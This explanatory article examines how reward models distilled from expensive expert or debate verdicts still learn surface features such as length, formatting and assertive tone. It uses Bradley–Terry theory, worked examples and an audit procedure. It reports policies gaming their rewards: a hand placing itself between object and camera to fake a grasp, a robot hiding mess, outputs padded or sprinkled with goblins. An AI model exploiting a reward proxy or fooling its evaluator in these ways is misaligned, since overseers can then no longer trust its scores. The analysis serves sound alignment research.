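# Reward models that learn the surface features of expensive verdicts

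## What a reward model is asked to learn from expensive verdicts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and gives a score that estimates how well a judge would rate the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The language model in training, called the policy, writes answers, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from AI feedback if another model supplies the judgements.

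A reward model learns to score answers from past judgements, and it can learn the wrong thing from them. If reviewers preferred correct answers, and those answers also happened to be long, a reward model that scores length will predict the reviewers' judgements quite well. A policy trained on it will then write long answers, whether or not they are correct. An obvious remedy is to collect better judgements, from experts who have time to check each claim or from a debate in front of a judge. These are expensive, so developers can buy only a few and must train a cheap model to predict the rest.

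### Why a model stands between the judge and the policy

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a sum with the known result. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose training reward comes from automatic verifiers where an answer can be right or wrong, and from a reward model where quality is a matter of preference.

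For the second sort of task, a person could in principle judge every answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That is impractical for every training example, so they use quick signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on that signal by hiding the mess under the rug. One remedy the paper lists is to obtain the slow judgement on a small share of cases and train a model to predict it on the others.

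In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work for video games and simulated robots. The policy acted in its environment, people picked the better of two short clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. All three processes ran at the same time, with the policy training on the reward model's predictions. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with the environment. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the general programme of learning a reward function from the user and optimising it. The method had reached its present form for text by 2022, when OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, its paper on the InstructGPT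 models. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and the policy trains to increase that number, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Developers can also use the score without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one that scores highest (best-of-N).

### What makes a verdict expensive

People could tell in three to five seconds which of two clips looked more like a backflip. Judging professional work takes far longer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), industry professionals compared pieces of work from 44 occupations without knowing who or what had produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

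A training run needs thousands of verdicts. In each round of preference training, the developers of Step 3.5 Flash sample eight responses to each of 512 prompts, and the reward model compares each of the 4,096 responses with a fixed reference answer. If each comparison took an expert an hour, just one of the run's many rounds would take 4,096 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work.

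An expensive verdict is a judgement that takes much time, expertise or computation. Such verdicts can come from expert review or from debate, in which a judge hears arguments for and against an answer before deciding on it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to produce reward labels when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists the extra computation needed for the arguments among its method's limitations. Long deliberation by a large language model can also take a lot of computation if a developer needs millions of verdicts.

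Distillation here means training a cheap reward model to reproduce expensive verdicts. (In machine learning, the word usually refers to training a small model to imitate a big one, which is a special case when the big model gives the verdicts.) Patwardhan and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a grading model to make comparisons in the style of their professionals. The grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The researchers built it to evaluate finished models and do not regard it as a full substitute for the experts, but the five-point gap is small enough to tempt anyone with 4,096 answers to score to use it instead. However, the agreement rate doesn't show which features the grader relied on. The professionals often weighed structure, style and formatting along with correctness, so part of the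 66% could come from features that are far easier to detect than a faulty calculation.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Most reward models learn from pairs. For a prompt $x$, the judge has preferred one answer, $y_c$ (chosen), to another, $y_r$ (rejected). The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives each answer a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. To connect scores to choices, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that the judge prefers $y_c$ at

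$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen answer pulls ahead. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

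The loss is small when the reward model gave the judge's choice a high probability, and large when that probability was low.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give a loss of 0.31. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

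Suppose the chosen answer is correct and 400 words long, and the rejected answer is wrong and 150 words long. A reward model that has learned to recognise the error scores them 2 and 1. A second reward model, which has learned only to count words and gives one point per 250, scores them 1.6 and 0.6. Both differences are 1, so both losses are 0.31, and this pair does not favour the model that recognises the error. Distinguishing the two models requires a different kind of pair, such as a wrong answer of 500 words and a correct one of 250. The word counter scores that wrong answer higher, again by 1 point.

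The loss rewards predicting the verdict, whatever the prediction is based on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and says that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator was using on the sampled data. The word counter example suggests that the score may not represent even those aspects. The judge in that example used only correctness, but the score can still represent any feature that accompanied correctness in the training pairs.

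The loss also discards most of what an expensive verdict contains. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts wrote detailed justifications for their rankings, but the formula above uses only which answer won. A verdict that took a professional an hour therefore provides at most one bit of information, the same limit as for a three-second glance. According to Lambert, Meta added a term to the loss in Llama 2 for how strongly the judge preferred the winner, but dropped it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

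Recent systems still use this loss or close variants of it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs with this loss. The developers treat its score as a proxy for quality. The reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* is generative, meaning that it writes out reasoning before giving a verdict, but its developers also train it on preference pairs with a loss of the same log-sigmoid form.

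### Substance and surface features

The substance of an answer consists of the properties that a careful verdict is meant to track, such as correctness and completeness. A surface feature is a property, such as length, tone or formatting, that can change while the substance stays the same. For example, an editor can add pleasantries to an answer, turn its paragraphs into bullet points or delete every "probably" without improving the reasoning.

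What counts as substance depends on what the developer wants the verdict to reflect, and real instructions to judges mix substance with surface features. *RM-Distiller* (2026), a method for distilling a large language model's judgements into a reward model, includes a guideline that tells the judge to look for correct reasoning and for every step needed to answer the question. Under helpfulness, it also calls for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging", so a reward model that favours a cheerful tone would be following the instructions in part. Under the same guideline, an assistant should be confident about what it knows and modest about what it does not, so a judge has to check whether a confident sentence is true before rewarding it. Human judges do not always check, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

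Length can be a surface feature or a sign of better content. A longer answer sometimes includes a missing step of a proof or the exception to a rule. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length bias, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, that detailed answers tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for length outright. It leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. A reward model would therefore misjudge some answers if it ignored length and others if it rewarded length for its own sake. Some length preferences have nothing to do with detail. The developers of T-pro 2.0, a Russian-language model, suspected that their reward model favoured answers of a particular size because the *T-pro 2.0* (2025) training pairs had an uneven distribution of lengths. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash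 include a length penalty in their reward.

Formatting also matters more in some tasks than in others. A client has reason to mark down a slide deck with overlapping text, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that formatting errors were the main reason their experts rejected GPT-5's work. But a tidy table adds little to an answer about drug interactions if the interactions it lists are wrong.

### The goblins

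A policy can pick up a surface feature that nobody had thought to list. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The mentions clustered in answers to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's personality options. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

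OpenAI's staff then examined the rewards by comparing training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward they had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Those outputs may have differed in other ways too (perhaps they were simply more playful), and OpenAI does not report rescoring an answer with only the creature removed. But the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and a writer can be playful without mentioning goblins, so the creature words were a surface feature even though playfulness is itself a matter of style.

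OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI attributes the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training, and describes a loop that could strengthen it, in which the policy's own outputs, including those with creature words, go back into the data for later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

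OpenAI does not say what it built this reward from, whether expensive verdicts or something else, so the case cannot show whether more careful judging would have prevented the goblin references. It does show that a small preference in a reward can spread widely and go unexplained for a long time, even at a company that was watching for verbal tics.

### Where a better verdict could help

A reward model can score answers wrongly because the verdicts it learns from don't reflect what matters, or because it predicts sound verdicts from the wrong features.

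Better verdicts help when the judge has been fooled. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping on the screen. A judge with a second camera angle would have caught it. Such errors are easy to miss from inside the process. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that because the same pool of people labelled its training data and graded its results, a good grade shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements capture what anyone cares about.

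The history of automatic scoring is also somewhat encouraging. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how translation and summarisation systems that were rewarded for sharing words with a reference text learned to produce disfluent strings of the right words, and how rewards that compared meaning significantly reduced the problem. That fix changed the scoring function itself, whereas distillation changes the labels and leaves open how the reward model predicts them. The word counter fitted a correct verdict as well as the model that had found the error, so it is unclear whether a better verdict gives a better reward model.

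## Why accurate verdicts can still teach surface features

A reward model can learn to reward length in three ways. The judge may favour long answers, so the verdicts themselves contain the preference. The judge may assess only quality, but the reward model cannot detect quality reliably and uses length as evidence of it. Or the reward model may be able to detect quality, but too few of its training labels mark the longer answer as worse, so it never learns to separate length from quality.

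Hiring a more careful judge can remove the judge's own bias toward longer answers, but it does not help a reward model that cannot detect the errors the judge found. Each verdict also takes longer, so there are fewer labels to train on.

### A worked example with length

The numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, the reward model fits a weighted sum to a graded verdict by least squares instead of minimising the Bradley–Terry loss.

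For each pair of answers, let $q$ be the true difference in quality and $L$ the difference in length. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r = 0.4$, so the longer answer is usually the better one. The judge's verdict is $q + bL$, where $b$ measures the judge's preference for length itself. The reward model can measure $L$ exactly, since counting words is easy, but it has only a noisy measurement of quality, $z = q + \text{noise}$. The noise is independent of everything else and has variance $s$. If $s = 0$, the reward model measures quality perfectly, and if $s = 1$, the noise varies as much as quality does.

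The weights that predict the verdict best are

$$w_L = b + \frac{rs}{1+s-r^2}, \qquad w_z = \frac{1-r^2}{1+s-r^2}.$$

| Judge's taste for length ($b$) | Noise in the reading ($s$) | Weight on length | Weight on the quality reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.457 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.457 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.331 | 0.174 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

When the judge favors length and the reading $z$ is noisy, the reward model's weight on length is 0.517. Replacing this judge with a perfect one removes the 0.3 that came from the judge's taste and leaves 0.217. The remaining weight improves the reward model's predictions because length helps compensate for the noise in $z$. Using $z$ alone would give an average squared error of 0.50, and adding length lowers it to 0.46.

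The reward model puts more weight on length as its own reading of quality gets worse. With a perfect judge, the length weight is 0.331 at $s = 4$, nearly twice the weight on that reading, and it reaches zero only when $s = 0$.

This matters for expensive verdicts because they often depend on things that a cheap reward model can't easily detect, such as a wrong unit deep in a spreadsheet. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.4. If a quick judge rewards qualities that the reward model detects fairly well ($s = 1$) and has a slight preference for length ($b = 0.1$), the length weight is 0.317. If an expert has no preference for length but rewards qualities that are harder to detect ($s = 4$), the length weight is 0.331. The better judge therefore produces a reward model that relies slightly more on length.

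An expensive verdict can also have a bias that the verdict it replaces lacked. Suppose the judge of a debate ignores length but favours a persuasive tone, so that the verdict is $q + 0.2T$, where $T$ is a difference in tone that is easy to measure and unrelated to both quality and length. The best weight on tone is then 0.2. Replacing the judge who liked length with this debate lowers the length weight from 0.517 to 0.217 but raises the tone weight from 0 to 0.2.

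The old bias may not disappear completely either. A commenter on the blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* imagines a quick judgement that correlates with true quality at 0.8, and a careful one that correlates at 0.95 but whose remaining errors closely resemble those of the quick one. If expert review works like this, it shrinks $b$ without bringing it to zero.

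### What the labels leave open

Even a reward model that reads quality exactly can pick up a length weight by chance. Suppose the judge has no taste for length but is inconsistent, so that random error with variance 1 enters each verdict. With $n$ verdicts, the typical error in the length weight is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,(1-r^2)}}.$$

With 100 verdicts and a correlation of $r = 0.4$ between quality and length, the typical error is 0.11. The error is as likely to penalise length as to reward it, and it shrinks as verdicts accumulate. But if $r = 0.99$, the typical error with 100 verdicts is 0.71, and reducing it to 0.11 takes about 4,200 verdicts, because length and quality rarely vary separately. If $r = 1$, they never do, and no number of verdicts is enough.

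In that last case the reward function is underdetermined, so many different reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in a small simulation with five items. Each item has three features that can affect quality and one spurious feature, which in this literature means a feature that predicts the labels without affecting quality. Only three comparisons in the data give a strict preference. Only one of these compares items that differ in the spurious feature, and those items differ by exactly the same amount in the second of the three features that can affect quality.

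The true weights are 0.1 for the useful feature and 0 for the spurious one, but only their sum affects the prediction. Weights of 0 and 0.1 would fit just as well, and so would 5 and −4.9. Repeating the comparison a million times would measure the sum more precisely but would not show how to divide it. Gradient descent starting from zero would give each feature 0.05, because both receive the same updates. When Moya and colleagues trained a reward model in this setting, the spurious feature kept a non-zero weight however many samples they added. Adding comparisons between items that differ only in the useful feature would resolve the ambiguity.

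Drawing on earlier work, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no amount of preference data fully determines the learned reward. Some of the remaining freedom is harmless, such as adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt. But when the comparisons never separate a spurious feature from a relevant one, the two can be indistinguishable to the reward model. They add that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, because training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

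### How the loss gives weight to a spurious feature

Moya and colleagues' main theory covers the ordinary case, in which spurious and useful features tend to occur together, rather than the extreme case of perfect confounding. They analyse Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their linear setting, training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss is a special case of DPO, so the results apply to reward models too.

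The theory makes three main assumptions:

- The learner describes each answer by a list of numerical features and scores it by a weighted sum. Some of the features are causal, meaning that they determine quality, and the rest are spurious.
- Changing a spurious feature while the causal ones stay fixed does not change people's preferences. In the worked example, this means $b = 0$.
- Differences in score stay small, so that a straight line can stand in for the curve $\sigma$ in the loss.

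With one causal and one spurious feature, their solution for the weight on the spurious feature reduces to

$$\theta_s \;\propto\; \frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average differences, chosen answer minus rejected answer, in the causal and the spurious feature. $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the averages of the squared differences, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average of the product of the two differences.

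The numerator contains two mechanisms. Moya and colleagues call the effect of $\mu_s$ mean spurious bias. If the chosen answers are longer on average, the learner starts putting weight on length at the first training step. They call the effect of $\Sigma_{cs}$ correlation leakage, because weight that belongs to the causal feature leaks into the spurious one. Leakage can occur even if chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. If longer answers still tend to be better in such a dataset, the formula gives length a negative weight, so the reward model penalises it. Balancing the average lengths may therefore replace a bias towards long answers with a bias against them.

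By their first theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" non-zero if either mechanism is present. The exceptions are datasets in which the two terms cancel exactly. These are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible datasets, but they include the ideal case. In the worked example, with a perfect judge and a perfect reading of quality, $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\mu_c$ both equal 1, up to a common factor, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ and $\mu_s$ both equal 0.4, so the numerator is $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. With noise of variance 1 in the reading, $\Sigma_{cc}$ rises to 2 while the numerator's other terms stay the same, and the formula gives $0.4/1.84 = 0.217$, the same weight as before.

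The cancellation also happens outside this example. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on a weighted sum of the causal features, which the learner sees exactly. Training is then ordinary logistic regression with the right variables, and with enough varied data it gives everything else a weight of zero. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, which presents the theory to a wider audience, describes spurious weights as inevitable under the theory's assumptions, even with unlimited data and labels that match true quality perfectly. That claim is too strong for the ideal case, but the ideal case describes real reward models poorly, because they have to infer correctness from text. Accurate labels fail to remove the spurious weight when something else is imperfect, and the most obvious candidate is the reward model's reading of substance.

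A spurious weight does no harm while the correlation behind it lasts. Counting words, for example, helps a reward model as long as longer answers are better. The weight becomes harmful when the correlation weakens or reverses. Moya and colleagues give an example from code, in which the correct expert solutions in the training data are long, but the reward model later has to score long, incorrect solutions from beginners. Training a policy can also break the correlation, since the policy can make its answers longer without making them better.

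The second main result divides the resulting error into two terms. The estimation term comes from having only $n$ labels, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The shift term comes from the weights the learner would have even with unlimited labels, so more data of the same kind doesn't change it. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has reason to find out which term is larger before paying for more expert reviews.

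### Tests with neural networks and hotels

Moya and colleagues then tested the theory on neural networks, where its assumptions no longer hold exactly. For each item they drew a hidden quality value, generated causal and spurious features from it, and scrambled all the features together with a fixed random network, so the learner's input did not separate the two kinds. They trained the learner on ordinary preference pairs and tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. Its accuracy was about 25%, below the 50% expected by chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

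The test's settings suggest why. The noise in the causal features had a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with only 0.15 for one of the spurious features, a deliberate shortcut. The learner had a rough measure of quality and a precise measure of the shortcut, much like the reward model in the worked example, which measures quality badly and length exactly. The test supports the claim that more data of the same kind does not help, but it does not show that the same is true for a learner that can measure quality well.

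In another test, researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities decided which hotel was better, so the verdicts were correct by construction. Other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on the formula but had a 0.99 correlation with its result. On new pairs of the same kind, the trained model chose the better hotel 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when they favored the worse hotel.

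The hotel test is the clearest evidence here that a language model can learn surface features from error-free verdicts. It doesn't show whether the model judged the hotels' quality poorly or saw too few informative pairs. Because lobby size and quality had a correlation of 0.99, they would have favored different hotels in very few of the 5,000 pairs. The researchers infer from their theorem and the neural-network test that more pairs of the same kind would not have helped.

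To remedy this, they propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on their two mechanisms, which describe a dataset as a whole, and studies how individual ties change a model's reliance on spurious features.

### The causal graph and its assumptions

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, arrows run from the prompt and answer to two groups of hidden factors. The causal factors contain the information needed to predict the reward, and the non-causal factors contain attributes such as length and style. In a standard reward model, both groups have arrows to the predicted reward. Yang and colleagues want to remove the arrow from the non-causal group, so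 that changing only the length of a mathematical solution, for example, would not change its score.

As the graph shows, a correlation between scores and length is not itself a fault. A reward model that scored $q$ exactly would pass the test of changing length alone, but its scores would still have a 0.4 correlation with length, because longer answers tend to be better in the worked example. Yang and colleagues require the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal factors. If length counts as one of those factors, this is stricter than requiring that scores stay the same when only length changes. To meet the independence condition in the worked example, a reward model would have to score something like $q - 0.4L$, which marks down the longer of two equally good answers. The two conditions agree only if length is unrelated to quality.

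A developer also cannot learn from drawing the graph which features belong in which group. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can separate the groups under certain assumptions. In the paper's simpler case, the developer has a measurable stand-in for the spurious attribute, such as word count. The paper defines the non-spurious factors as those independent of the stand-in, and shows that a learner can recover them if the stand-in has enough influence on the spurious ones. However, if correct answers tend to be longer, correctness is not independent of word count, and the method may discard part of the substance along with the length.

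Preference data cannot show whether this has happened. In the worked example with $b = 0.3$, verdicts rise by 0.7 on average for each unit of length, of which 0.4 comes from longer answers being better and 0.3 from the judge's taste for length. A perfect judge would produce the same slope if quality had a correlation of 0.7 with length, so someone who has only the verdicts and word counts cannot tell the two cases apart.

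Ng and colleagues also consider the case where nobody has named the spurious attribute. They suppose that several people label the data, each relying on some of the hidden factors. One labeller might use factors 1 to 4 and another factors 3 to 5. The method keeps the factors that all labellers share, here 3 and 4, and treats them as the substance. Besides some technical conditions, this requires that every labeller uses every factor that matters and that no spurious factor is common to all of them.

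Both requirements are doubtful for expensive verdicts. If only the pharmacist on a panel checks for drug interactions, the method discards that factor as a personal quirk. If a confident tone sways every reviewer, the method keeps tone as a factor. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor used by all labellers is indistinguishable from a true one. The problem is worst when a developer takes all the labels from one judge, such as a single language model that decides debates, because every factor the judge uses is then common to all the labels.

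Lamparth and colleagues also conclude that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causal. They use a more modest definition, under which a feature is spurious if it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Whether length is spurious then depends on the list. It is spurious if the list includes true quality $q$. If the list contains only the noisy reading $z$, length adds information and counts as relevant, even though padding an answer does not improve it. They accept that their definition may class length as relevant for this sort of reason.

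They write that a finer division would require stronger assumptions, such as access to interventions or to labels known to be correct. The simplest intervention is to lengthen an answer without improving it and have the judge evaluate it again. If the verdict changes, some of the preference for length came from the judge. If it doesn't, the correlation between verdicts and length came from the answers, and the reward model may still learn to use it.

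## Checking the verdicts before training on them

A developer can look for surface preferences in a set of verdicts before training anything on it. The check has four steps:

1. Measure the surface features of both answers in every pair.
2. Find out how well those features alone predict the verdicts.
3. Ask judges with more time or expertise to repeat a random sample of the judgements.
4. Compare how strongly each feature predicts the quick verdicts and the careful ones.

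A script can easily do the first two steps. The third takes hours of expert time, but a second opinion on the same answers can sometimes show whether a judge prefers longer answers for their length or because they tend to be better.

### Counting the features

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) carried out the first step on four collections of preference pairs. They counted words and looked for bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. The table covers three of these features. Each cell gives the figure for preferred answers, then for rejected ones.

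| Dataset | Judge | Average words | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, scoring four aspects | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |

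In Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers, users preferred longer answers with more formatting. GPT-4 did too when it judged answers in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's format preferences are typically stronger than people's. The comparison is rough, since the two datasets contain different answers, and the winners in AlpacaEval may use more bold text simply because better models do.

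Averages can also hide a preference for a rare feature. In RLHFlow-Preference, bold text appears in 2.40% of the winning answers and 1.74% of the losing ones. The difference is only 0.66 percentage points because most answers contain no bold text. But among the pairs in which exactly one answer has bold text, that answer won at least 58% of the time. (This is 2.40/(2.40 + 1.74), and the share is higher if some pairs have bold text on both sides.) Counting wins within the pairs that differ in a feature is therefore safer than comparing averages over the whole dataset.

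A few such pairs can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, deleted the samples that contained the format they were studying, and trained a reward model on the rest. When two test answers differed only in whether they had a list, the model chose the one with the list 51% of the time. They then added training pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Adding 0.14% of such pairs, about 100 at most, raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

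The added pairs differ only in format, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by rewarding the format, and the filtered data contains no counterexamples. Ordinary preference data contains some, so the same share of biased verdicts might do less harm there. But a small gap in the labels doesn't guarantee a small bias in the model. A reward model trained on RLHFlow-Preference, where the gap for bold text is 0.66 points, chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 95.5% of the time. For lists, where the gap is over four points, it chose the list version only 68.5% of the time.

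Deleting the formatted samples did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the filtered data and found that a policy trained with it still used more bold text and lists than before training.

### Predicting the verdicts from the features alone

For the second step, the developer fits a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences between the two answers in word count, bold text and so on. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of measured features in place of the reward model's score. The developer then tests the regression's predictions on new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

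A result well above 50% does not prove that the judges were careless. In the earlier worked example, longer answers tend to be better. If the differences in quality and length follow a normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdict and length, then the longer answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The longer answer wins 71% of the time with the judge biased toward length ($b = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.61$), and it still wins 63% of the time with the perfect judge ($\rho = 0.4$).

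A result near 50% does not rule out a surface feature that predicts the verdicts, because the list of features may omit it. A regression on length alone would also miss correlation leakage if chosen and rejected answers have the same average length.

### Repeating a sample of the judgements

The second group of judges should see a random sample of the same answer pairs, without the first verdicts. If a developer sends them only pairs in which the longer answer won, every changed verdict will favour the shorter answer, even if the changes are pure noise.

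In the worked example, the judge who likes length disagrees with the perfect judge on 7.7% of pairs, always by picking the longer answer. If the perfect judge repeated 400 of the judgements, about 31 would change. Real judges also change their minds at random, in both directions, so a taste for length would show up as an imbalance, such as 50 changes towards the shorter answer and 19 towards the longer. If each comparison takes an expert an hour, this sample takes 400 hours.

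The last step is to fit the same regression to the quick and the careful verdicts on the sample, and compare the weights.

| Weight in quick verdicts | Weight in careful verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | Quick judges favoured the feature itself |
| Large | Equally large | The feature accompanies quality, or both groups favour it |
| Near zero | Large | Careful judges have a bias of their own, or notice a kind of quality that the feature accompanies |
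| Near zero | Near zero | Neither group's verdicts show a preference for the feature |

Often the weight will fall only part of the way, as it would in the worked example, from 0.7 to 0.4.

### When the feature accompanies quality

The check does not show why a weight stays large. Experts may prefer long legal answers because they mention the exceptions to a rule, or because length itself impresses experts as much as it does the quick judges.

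Counterfactual pairs can help decide between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a format, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. Counting each tie as half a win, it chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with a list 75.75% of the time, and the version with exclamation marks 80.5% of the time. Since the content stayed the same, the judge was favoring the formatting itself. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with people, so human votes for formatted answers in Chatbot Arena may partly reflect better content.

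The correlations can mislead, as they do for exclamation marks. In UltraFeedback, the answers that GPT-4 preferred contained exclamation marks slightly less often than the rejected ones (22.5% against 24.0%), so the first step of the check would have suggested a slight preference against them. The judging instructions differed between the two cases, which may explain part of the contrast.

Length is harder to test this way, because an editor can rarely add 200 words without adding or obscuring something.

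### What careful judges found in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, provide direct evidence of what careful judging can fix. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. In hidden instructions, they told the models to be cautious and uncertain in some answers, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and authoritative and persuasive in others, as if very knowledgeable.

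Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their rate of pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. The three researchers carefully annotated a subset of 300 answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
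| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

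More careful judging therefore removed the apparent link between an assertive tone and accuracy, and may have reversed it. The reversal is less certain because the researchers' percentages represent only 6 of 48, 12 of 59 and 14 of 57 answers. Chance could explain the rise from 12.5% to 24.6%, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

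Careful verdicts can also correlate with a surface feature when quick ones don't. When Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the language, crowdworkers reported similar error rates for simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%). The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones. That difference could be chance too, but if it is real, a reward model trained on the researchers' careful labels is more likely to learn to reward complex language.

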